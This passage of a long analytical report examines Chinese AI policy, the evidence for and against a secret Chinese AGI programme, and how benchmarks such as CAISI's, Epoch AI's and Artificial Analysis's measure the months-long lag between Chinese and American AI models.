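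The Chinese state does help AI companies. Some large Chinese banks aim to increase lending to innovative firms by around 30 percent, according to Triolo. Charles Sun of the Yale School of Management says that the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent price advantage for domestic products in government purchasing, and that subsidies have reportedly halved the electricity costs of some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. Z.ai adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final because public-sector customers had come to expect it. According to Sun, the state rewards companies for moving in its preferred direction but does not tell them which models to build.

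A Chinese company could reach AGI with a lot of state help even if no leader in Beijing had ever decided to pursue it. That may be enough to worry Americans who mainly fear coming second. But it would call for a different response than a secret government project would, because foreigners can observe more about companies that depend on customers and outside investors.

Press reports since 2025 have also described official limits on foreign travel by leading AI researchers. If the reports are accurate, the limits suggest that Beijing considers these researchers' knowledge sensitive. A government worried only about trade secrets, or about the United States recruiting its scientists, would have reason to impose the same limits.

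Official statements from 2026 are just as ambiguous. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics notes that the five-year plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one, and refers to winning "the strategic initiative" in "fierce international competition". He finds it strikingly similar to the American AI Action Plan. But the planners use this language about technology and the economy in general. Geopolitechs' *What is AGI* finds official Chinese statements about AGI more cautious than the American debate.

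### What a state AGI programme would look like

Public plans are a good guide to what Beijing wants from companies and local officials, who have to read them to know what to do, but they are a poor guide to secret projects. Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledges that he cannot see into China's defence sector, where such a project might well be.

In an invented example, an analyst starts with a 20 percent estimate that a secret AGI programme exists. The analyst assumes that the government's public plans would contain no AGI target 80 percent of the time if it had such a programme, and 95 percent of the time if it didn't. Finding no target then lowers the estimate only to about 17 percent. A huge concentration of chips would be harder to hide. If a programme could conceal one only 30 percent of the time, finding no sign of it would lower the original estimate to about 7 percent. But that assumes the programme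 needs huge numbers of chips, which might be wrong if it followed Zhu's ideas instead of Silicon Valley's.

CSET's *China's Advanced AI Research* proposes a permanent "watchboard" that would use public sources to track Chinese work on general AI. The most useful signs to track would be those that industrial policy alone is unlikely to produce.

| Sign | Would industrial policy produce it too? | Seen by late 2026? |
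|---|---|---|
| A deadline or dedicated budget for AGI | Unlikely | No |
| The state moves advanced chips from many companies to one project | Unlikely | No public sign |
| The state merges rival laboratories or puts one in charge | Unlikely | No; dozens of firms still compete |
| Leading researchers stop publishing and the best models stay secret | Unlikely | No; Alibaba has closed its flagship's weights but still sells access |
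| The state builds an enormous computing cluster | Possibly | Feasibility studies planned |
| A national drive for Chinese-made chips | Yes | Yes |

Rendall and colleagues likewise see nothing yet like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The most important sign to watch is probably the use of computing clusters. In 2025 the State Council asked for progress in the technology behind them, and in 2026 the planners called for studies of whether to build them. If a finished cluster's chips were rented to thousands of businesses, that would fit the existing policy of spreading AI through the economy. But if the government reserved the cluster for one laboratory's training run, that would be the clearest public evidence so far of a state AGI programme.

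### Could American talk of a race start one?

Ó hÉigeartaigh fears that the race narrative will become a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whether it does depends on how Chinese leaders respond to it. They might be unable to tell how serious the Americans are and decide that they cannot risk being second.

Both China and the United States have previously treated foreign work on AI in general as a reason to do more themselves. In its 2017 plan, the State Council observed that the major developed countries were making AI a national strategy, and concluded that China must do so too. American officials and defence companies then used that plan to argue for a stronger American effort.

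Beijing has also responded to American chip controls, but by pursuing self-reliance in chips rather than a visible AGI programme. American talk about AGI seems to have had less effect than the controls. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AGI more than a year before the 15th Five-Year Plan, which still gave AGI only part of a sentence. One possible explanation comes from Zhu, who sees the AGI race as a struggle to control the narrative, in which American claims draw the world's capital to American companies and discourage investment elsewhere. An official who agreed with him would see American talk of AGI largely as marketing, and might respond by promoting Chinese AI in the same way.

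Talk of a race could still do damage by weakening the people in China who argue for caution. Samm Sacks of New America, a Washington think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks told Transformer that one Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is a single second-hand remark, but it describes a plausible way for the race narrative to spread. Chinese leaders could become less willing to listen to people who want to slow down, even if they don't believe in AGI.

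Aschenbrenner expected the Communist Party to recognise the importance of AGI eventually. If American models began to do most AI research, Beijing would have a strong reason to start an AGI programme whatever American politicians had said. The American government's actions would then matter more than any softening of its language, but so far those actions have been less consistent than its speeches. Rendall and colleagues take the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China as a sign that Washington has not always behaved as though it were in a race either.

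## How far behind the American frontier are Chinese models?

Most independent measurements from 2026 put the best Chinese models between four and eight months behind the best American ones. The companies' own results suggest a shorter lag, and one leaderboard shows almost none. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what people test and how they calculate the lag.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

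To measure a capability lag, a tester rates every model on a single scale, then looks for the date when an American model first reached the Chinese model's current rating.

For the rating, CAISI uses a version of item response theory, a statistical method that comes from the analysis of exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

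P(success) = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI estimated each ability (θ) and difficulty (δ) by finding the values that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. It gave equal weight to each field, such as mathematics or hacking, and to each benchmark within a field. It then converted the abilities to a scale on which every extra 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure).

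In results published on 1 May, CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro 800 points, compared with 1260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 999 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. DeepSeek's model performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months.

A 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by 3^(460/200), or about 12.5. If DeepSeek has a 50 percent chance of solving a task (odds of 1 to 1), GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance (12.5 to 1). If DeepSeek has a 97 percent chance (about 32 to 1), GPT-5.5 has a 99.8 percent chance (about 404 to 1).

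| DeepSeek's chance of solving the task | GPT-5.5's chance | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 58% | 48 |
| 50% | 93% | 43 |
| 90% | 99% | 9 |
| 97% | 99.8% | 3 |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but the gap in scores is very large on hard tasks and very small on easy ones. Real benchmarks mix hard and easy tasks, which also shrinks the gap between average scores. If half the tasks in a benchmark came from the top row and half from the bottom row, DeepSeek would average about 54 percent and GPT-5.5 about 79 percent.

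### Public tests and held-out tests

On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of graduate-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96. On three public sets of high-school competition mathematics, the two models were within about three points of each other. On PortBench, CAISI's held-out programming test, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On the non-public part of ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, DeepSeek scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79.

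DeepSeek may have trained on the public questions, but the public tests are also the easy ones, and the worked example shows that easy tests hide differences between models whether or not anyone has cheated. A better comparison uses two programming tests on which GPT-5.5 does about equally well. GPT-5.5 scored 81 percent on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 78 percent on PortBench, while DeepSeek fell from 74 to 44. The drop isn't peculiar to DeepSeek, since GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, fell from 73 to 41. PortBench may be better at separating strong models from weaker ones, or developers in both countries may tune their models to SWE-Bench.

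Public tests may overstate the abilities of Chinese models. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, says that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. In *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*, the blogger thezvi saw the same pattern in Z.ai's June model, though he did not find it extreme.

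The pattern also predates 2026. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored within half a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, a public test of general knowledge. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40 percent and GPT-5 scored 73.5 percent. Cybench is also public, so difficulty and subject matter can produce a wide gap even when the questions aren't secret.

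### Where to start counting

CAISI gives DeepSeek's score a margin of error of 28 points either way. The American frontier rose about 460 points in the roughly eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and at that rate 28 points is about two weeks of progress.

The choice of starting date matters more. In its comparison with GPT-5, CAISI counted from the release of the American model that the Chinese one matched. Epoch AI counts from the day the American frontier moved past that level. It takes the best Chinese model available on a given day and looks up its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. It then finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better, ignoring differences of less than a point.

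The two rules can produce very different lags for the same model. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index, just above the 150 of GPT-5, which was then more than eight months old. But no American model clearly beat 151.6 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Kimi K2.6 was therefore eight months behind by the first rule and five by the second.

Epoch's figure then grows by a day every day until a better Chinese model appears. Averaged over every day from 2023 through 2025, it was seven months, and it ranged from four to 14. It peaked in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

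Epoch's later calculation found an average lag of four months for January to May 2026. It compares open-weight models with closed ones rather than China with the United States, but Chinese models led the open-weight field, and the best closed Chinese model in the data scored no higher than the best open one. Epoch used a lenient test for catching up. It recalculated its index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5 percent of them. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

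### Hacking tests

Government testers have measured the lag in hacking more closely than in most other skills, because open-weight models make those abilities available to anyone. The UK AI Security Institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. Its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models from four months earlier, and that DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one from five months earlier.

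UK AISI also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that a human expert would need about 20 hours to break into. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a model nearly seven months older. Long attacks require a model to follow a plan for hours and recover from mistakes, so a model can fail even if it can do each step separately. UK AISI treats these results as weaker evidence than those from the short tasks because it has only a few such networks.

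CAISI agreed with the shorter estimate for GLM-5.2. In its July assessment, the model matched Opus 4.6 in hacking, which put it four months behind, compared with six months overall.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month, with better scores than GLM-5.2. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives K3's score as 32 percent. The leading American models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 never reached arbitrary code execution, the stage at which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

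K3 did better on "The Last Ones", averaging 17 of 32 steps and completing the attack in one of ten attempts. The best American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times out of ten. The institutes based K3's overall hacking score on ExploitBench alone, so that score is much less certain than those of other models.

Irregular, a private security company, also tested K3. Its *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve any of the company's multi-stage attack scenarios. Every publicly evaluated model had scored zero on them at the end of 2025, and closed models began to solve them in early 2026. That suggests K3 is several months behind closed models on this kind of task. K3 solved none of Irregular's hardest tests, which require finding new flaws in real software.

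The most recent estimate is slightly longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking-only version of Epoch's index and estimates that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, from August, performed at the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

### Percentages and rankings

News reports often give the gap as a percentage. Bloomberg Intelligence compares the best American and Chinese scores on LiveBench, a benchmark of questions, puzzles and tasks. In October 2026, the best Anthropic model scored 83.4 points and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash scored 81.1, a gap of about 3 percent, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence gave a similar figure, 2.7 percent, earlier that year.

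Converting such a percentage gap into months requires knowing how fast scores were rising. If the leading American score on LiveBench had been rising by half a point a month, DeepSeek's 2.3-point deficit would equal nearly five months of progress. At five points a month, it would equal two weeks. A small percentage gap near the top of a test may also reflect a large difference in ability, as on GPQA. Bloomberg Intelligence's own analyst cautioned that such rankings shift. Only three of LiveBench's top 15 models were Chinese.

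Results from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, seem to contradict LiveBench's. The company's Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks into one score. In November, the best American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The 18-point gap is 28 percent of the American score.

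Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that open-weight models were 4.4 months behind closed ones, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The estimate uses data from METR, which rates models by the length of the tasks, in human working time, that they complete half the time. Mozilla campaigns for open models, and its chief technology officer called the report partly advocacy, but the figure is close to Epoch's.

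| Date (2026 unless stated) | Source | What was compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to December 2025 | Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models, many benchmarks | 7 months on average since 2023; range 4 to 14 |
| Early in the year | Stanford | Top American and Chinese models | 2.7% |
| May | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| Data to May | Epoch AI | Open and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months; 6 under the stricter rule |
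| July | CAISI | GLM-5.2, four fields | About 6 months; 4 in hacking |
| July | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| July | UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3, exploit development | 32% against 76% |
| September | Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open and closed models, length of task | 4.4 months |
| October | Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, LiveBench | 3% |
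| By November | Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| November | Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Intelligence Index | 47 points against 65 |

### What developers report about themselves

DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old, but CAISI estimated that it was eight months behind the American frontier. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between those of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI measured it at 42 percent on PortBench, where the older Opus 4.6 had scored 60 percent.

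Neither case requires anyone to have made up a score. CAISI reran GPQA-Diamond on both Chinese models and got the results that the developers had reported. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. A developer can leave out a benchmark on which its model does badly, and it has every reason to do so. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, but it beat the stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

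American developers, like Chinese ones, seem to report higher benchmark scores than independent testers find. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) matched 194 self-reported scores with independent scores for the same model and benchmark. The self-reported scores averaged 5 percentage points higher, with no statistically significant difference between the two countries, though 194 pairs may be too few to detect a modest one. A fair comparison should therefore discount both sides' claims, since comparing an American company's own score with an independent score for a Chinese model would exaggerate the lag.

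Five points is a lot when GPT-5.5's measured lead over DeepSeek on GPQA is only six. SPAR's own estimates of the American lead, from March, ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 percent depending on the method.

### Can anyone trust CAISI's eight months?

CAISI's figures are among the most detailed, but it is part of the US government. Its parent agency, NIST, says the Trump administration's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". A reader in China might reasonably suspect that CAISI would prefer to find American models ahead.

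It isn't obvious which result would serve American officials best. They could cite a long lag as a sign that existing policy is working, while an agency that wants more money or tougher rules could cite a short one. CAISI has also published findings that favour Chinese developers. It called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and it found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. UK AISI's results on GLM-5.2 offer some confirmation, though Britain is an American ally and the two institutes work together. Epoch's results are more independent and suggest a somewhat shorter lag.

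Because PortBench is private, outsiders have to trust that its tasks are fair and that CAISI didn't choose them to make Chinese models look bad. CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it has promised a fuller description of PortBench. Private tests run by others offer a further check. DeepSeek did about as badly on one of them, the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation's ARC-AGI-2, as it did on PortBench.

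A model can also score badly because the tester ran it badly. CAISI ran the Chinese models with the settings their developers recommend. It tested a compressed version of GLM-5.2, but that seems to be the version Z.ai offers to customers. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt from Z.ai and found that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it. If anything, these choices should have helped the Chinese models.

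Other test settings may have put the Chinese models at a disadvantage. CAISI ran every model on programming and hacking tasks through the same simple agent program. UK AISI also made no special effort to get the best out of open models, and it thinks its results slightly understate what they can do. For the capability tests in July, CAISI switched off the outer layer of safeguards on the American models, which ordinary customers cannot do. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do, but it makes the American models look more capable, at least at hacking, than the versions on sale.

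CAISI also let every model process up to the same amount of text, although this costs much less with Chinese models. In UK AISI's tests, one attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so about 70 DeepSeek attempts cost as much as one with Opus. The lag would probably be shorter if the models were compared at equal cost. But more attempts help only if the model sometimes succeeds, and K3 might still have failed to take control of Chrome's engine at equal cost.

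Together, these objections could plausibly take a month or two off CAISI's estimate. They don't make a good case for parity.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

All of these comparisons depend on models that testers can access. Epoch warns that leading closed laboratories don't always release their strongest models, so its estimate may understate the lag. In arguing that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, thezvi explicitly leaves out Anthropic's Mythos models and counts from the date of public release.

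Chinese developers hold models back too. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights because of the cybersecurity risk, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Open-weight comparisons may also omit some of the strongest Chinese models because, like Qwen4-Max, they are closed.

If American companies wait longer than Chinese companies to release finished models, the true lag is longer than the public one. Suppose an American company finishes a model in January and releases it in May, while a Chinese company finishes an equally good model in October and releases it in November. The public sees a lag of six months, but the Chinese company finished its model nine months after the American one. Few people outside the companies know how long these waits are, and the waits probably vary from model to model. But American companies have more rivals at the frontier to hide their best work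 from, and they have openly restricted some models, so accounting for the waits would more likely lengthen the estimated lag than shorten it.

### Is the lag growing?

By late 2026 there was evidence both that the gap was narrowing and that it was not. The clearest sign of narrowing comes from UK AISI, which used the same 70 short hacking tasks so that it could compare results over time. On those tasks, open-weight models were six to ten months behind the frontier through most of 2025 and four to five months behind by mid-2026.

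CAISI's estimate also fell, from eight months in May to six in July, but the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Between the two reports, CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, on which DeepSeek had done badly, and added ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 did badly. On PortBench, which both reports used, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and DeepSeek 44. Much of the apparent catching up in those two months may therefore have been in skills that PortBench doesn't test, or may not have been real.

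Bloomberg Intelligence reports the steepest fall in the gap. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports an average gap of 10 to 15 percent over the year before June 2026, with a drop to 9 percent in May and 6 percent in June. Bloomberg's figure then fell to 3 percent in the autumn. However, the gap between two sides' scores on a test tends to shrink as the scores approach the maximum, even if the trailing side isn't catching up.

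*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) points to practical use instead of scores. It says that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, whereas GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic rich. Chinese models have made real progress by passing this threshold of usefulness, but American models passed it earlier and kept improving.

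Other evidence suggests that the lag has stayed the same or grown. Epoch's average lag for open-weight models was three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and four months in early 2026. On Artificial Analysis's index, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored 60 in August, three points behind the leader, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 18 points behind in November. Some of that increase comes from changes to the index. After a new edition in September, Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, ten points less than the August leader, although it was a newer model. By November the index also included a test of how often models make things up, on which Chinese models did slightly worse. American companies also released stronger models in those months, so the gap in ability probably widened, but by less than the 15-point increase on the index.

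Tom's Hardware forecasts that the lag could reach nine months if limits on chips and distillation tighten. The main measurement it cites is Epoch's lag of six to seven months, which covers only hacking.

Short-term trends are unreliable partly because the lag falls whenever a strong Chinese model appears and then rises until the next one, so a measurement taken the week after a launch will make the lag look smaller than it usually is. The Korea Times reported, for example, that Kimi K3 fell in Artificial Analysis's rankings after July because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models.

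Extrapolation makes this worse. Mozilla calculates that the length of task open models can complete doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones about 11 months after September 2026, but in November the leaderboards were moving the other way. In December, Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* argued that Epoch's index had consistently shown China nowhere close to catching up in general ability. That seems a fair reading of the past two years, though the index may be slow to reflect a change.

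The difference in ability can also grow while the lag in months stays the same. At the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, six months of American progress would raise a model's chance of succeeding at a task from 50 percent to about 87 percent. If American progress became twice as fast and Chinese models stayed six months behind, the increase would be from 50 percent to about 98 percent. In April 2026, UK AISI observed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since its testing began, with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Its estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag is based on how long Chinese models took to match earlier, weaker models, and AISI warns that the estimate does not predict how long the next step will take.

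## Why is the same evidence read as both parity and a wide lag?

When DeepSeek released V4 in April 2026, two fellows at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, drew different conclusions from the same estimate that the United States was about seven months ahead. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), Chris McGuire wrote that the American lead was holding and that chip controls were working. Jessica Brandt wrote that China was "not far behind" and suggested sanctions on companies that distil American models. Their colleague Michael Horowitz thought the gap between the best models was the wrong thing to watch, and asked which country was putting AI to use faster.

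Whether a seven-month lead is narrow or wide depends on what the lead is for. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. Without one, people can call almost any lead too small. Three episodes show how a test result turns into a headline and then a policy demand.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

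DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 20 January 2025. It came close to OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and programming tests, and commentators soon repeated that it had cost $5.6 million. That figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on an earlier model, V3. DeepSeek calculated it by multiplying the hours its Nvidia H800 chips had run by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

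| Stage of training V3 | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Final tuning | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's reported training cost of $5.6 million covers about 57 days of work on a cluster of 2,048 chips. The company stated in its report that the figure left out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries, failed runs and the purchase of the chips. At $30,000 each, the chips would have cost about $61 million, or 11 times the reported figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis put DeepSeek's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million.

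DeepSeek built R1 on top of V3 and later put the cost of the extra training at $294,000. The $5.6 million reported for V3 was a plausible price for one successful run, but people compared it with American companies' entire budgets. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which would make DeepSeek's run several times cheaper, not hundreds of times. He also argued that training costs were falling about fourfold a year anyway, so someone was bound to produce a cheaper model. Amodei was defending his own company, but his figure compares one training run with another.

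On 27 January, Nvidia's shares fell 17 percent and the company lost about $590 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. Investors feared that developers would need far fewer chips. The shares regained about 9 percent the next day.

Opponents of export controls concluded that the controls had failed, because DeepSeek had built a strong model under them. Supporters replied that the H800 was legal to export until Washington tightened the rules in October 2023, and that DeepSeek's founder had named chip bans, not money, as his main problem. Amodei argued that R1 made controls more important. David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, took R1 as proof that Trump had been right to cancel President Biden's executive order on AI.

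R1couldn't settle the argument about export controls, because it didn't show what DeepSeek would have done with more chips than it had.

### GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that prominent people in Silicon Valley praised Z.ai's GLM-5.2 over one weekend in June 2026 for matching Anthropic's Opus 4.8 at agentic tasks. The Trump administration was still debating how to release two stronger Anthropic models safely. One security researcher told Axios that restricting American models as Chinese ones improved could leave defenders less able to anticipate attacks. Sacks, who had left the czar's post by then, said that month that the American lead was six to nine months. CAISI estimated six months in July, the bottom of his range.

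Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. According to NDTV, it topped a coding leaderboard run by Arena within hours, the first Chinese model to do so. *Trump's AI advisor says Kimi K3 shows* (Constantin, 2026) collected reactions a day later. Sacks said that K3 showed "how you lose the AI race" and warned about American regulation. The investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy. Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the AI industry, questioned the trillion dollars American companies were spending on infrastructure.

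The mood changed within a week, when CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, published a joint test in which K3 did much worse than American models at turning software flaws into working attacks. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, cited the finding as though it applied to frontier AI as a whole, although CAISI and UK AISI had called their assessment preliminary and limited it to hacking. A columnist in Semafor's *View* reported that the early technical verdict on K3 was "meh", partly because the model used so much text to reach its answers.

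NDTV made a similar mistake in the other direction. It reported that leading Chinese models were only four to seven months behind, without mentioning that UK AISI had tested only hacking. One executive it interviewed predicted that "soon there won't be a gap at all".

scaling01, an independent analyst, calculated K3's lag in several ways just after the launch:

| Measure | K3's lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
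| Epoch's index (preliminary), nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch's index, fitted trend lines | 6.1 months |
| Time for Chinese models to reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, if trends hold | 11 months |

The same person did all four calculations, so the differences don't come from national loyalty. The Artificial Analysis index gave 58 percent of its weight to agentic work and short coding problems, which K3 was good at. Epoch's method accounts for how hard each test is. The last row also differs because it forecasts when Chinese developers will catch up with a particular American model, instead of looking back to when American developers reached K3's level. A journalist could therefore accurately report either six weeks or 11 months.

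K3's later fall from third to ninth on the Artificial Analysis index had more to do with timing than with the model. Moonshot launched K3 seven days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 37 days after Anthropic's Fable 5, before the next round of American releases.

### October's record low and November's widening gap

On 5 October, Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at a record low of 3 percent, down from 15 percent earlier in the year. The Straits Times said the gains raised questions about the usefulness of chip restrictions. By 27 November, Tom's Hardware had warned that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, partly because of tighter chip rules.

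The 3 percent figure is how far one model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, trailed on one benchmark, LiveBench. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) tested an updated version of V4.1-Flash on a new edition of its own index. It scored 32, 45 percent below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58. The update presumably improved the model, so almost all of the difference between the 3 and 45 percent gaps must come from the tests.

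The same index gives a rough way to separate changes in the tests from changes in the models:

| Edition of the index | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap | Main cause of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 27 October | – | – | 3 points | – |
| From 27 October | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 points | New tests |
| Late November | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 47 | 18 points | New American model |

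If the November scores come from the October edition, nine of the 15 extra points came from the tests and six from the models. Chip controls could have contributed to the six points from the models by slowing the Chinese response, but they cannot explain the nine that came from the tests.

Those nine points may still reflect a real difference that the old tests missed. Artificial Analysis now bases 60 percent of its index on private questions or hidden answers. IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, notes that open models had not become worse overnight and suggests that the new edition removed score inflation caused by public questions. But Artificial Analysis also added a test of scientific research, on which Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 34 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63. Kimi K3.1 Pro beat every American model on Terminal-Bench 4.0,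 another part of the index.

### Mistakes that keep coming back

People often treat a launch-day score as a trend. K3's preliminary score on Epoch's index was exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, as thezvi pointed out in *On Kimi K3*, but the model looked like a leap because it arrived near the top of the rankings. He put it at least four months behind and probably six. Moonshot also chose the 35 benchmarks it published at launch. According to scaling01, 24 of them tested vision or agentic work, and none tested hacking or handling long texts.

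Another mistake is to judge a whole country by one model. McGuire concluded from V4 that Chinese companies weren't closing the gap, and three months later a different Chinese company released a stronger model. Similarly, much of the American lead belongs to two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, which held the top five places on the Artificial Analysis index in October. Google's best model scored 50, closer to Kimi K3.1 Pro than to the leader.

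People also mistake low prices for technical strength, as they did with R1. A company may charge little because it is efficient, subsidized or fighting for customers. A Bloomberg Intelligence analyst described a brutal price war in China and thought the industry might not make a profit until 2030. The price per word can also mislead if a model needs more words to finish a job. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* puts K3's average cost per task at $0.94, compared with $1.04 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $1.80 for Opus 4.8. K3 was only slightly cheaper than GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two American models.

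Finally, writers treat the lag of open-weight models as the lag of Chinese models. Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, so the two lags are often similar, but they can differ a lot. Moonshot had promised Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights but hadn't released them when Artificial Analysis ran its October tests. The gap was 12 points counting that model, but 26 points counting only models whose weights people could already download.

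Some people who accept the measured lag argue that China has other advantages that will soon erase it. Qian examines several and finds most of them weak. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for example, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power cannot replace missing chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

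### Two readings, the same demands

| | Fewer rules | Tighter controls on China |
|---|---|---|
| China is close | Sacks on Kimi K3: regulation is how America loses | Brandt on V4: punish companies that distil American models |
| China is far behind | Sacks again, six days later | McGuire on V4: controls work, so close the loopholes |

In less than a week, Sacks used opposite readings of K3 to argue for light regulation. Both arguments have some logic. If China is close, America has no time to spare for rules, and if China is far behind, light regulation seems to be working and there is no reason to change it. People who favour chip controls can likewise treat a small gap as a reason to tighten them and a large one as proof that they work.

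None of these arguments is necessarily wrong. McGuire, for instance, predicts that closing the loopholes would lengthen the American lead from months to years, and later measurements could count against that prediction. But if a speaker would demand the same policy at a gap of 3 percent and at 45 percent, the argument doesn't depend on the measurement. A useful question is how large the gap would have to be before the speaker changed position.

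Thezvi thinks many people want another "DeepSeek moment" because they oppose AI regulation or want OpenAI and Anthropic to fail. He also has strong views, including that selling China more chips in response would be suicidal, and a longer lag suits his case for precautions. His estimate for K3 is nonetheless close to the one scaling01 calculated from Epoch's data.

### What Chinese media and developers claim

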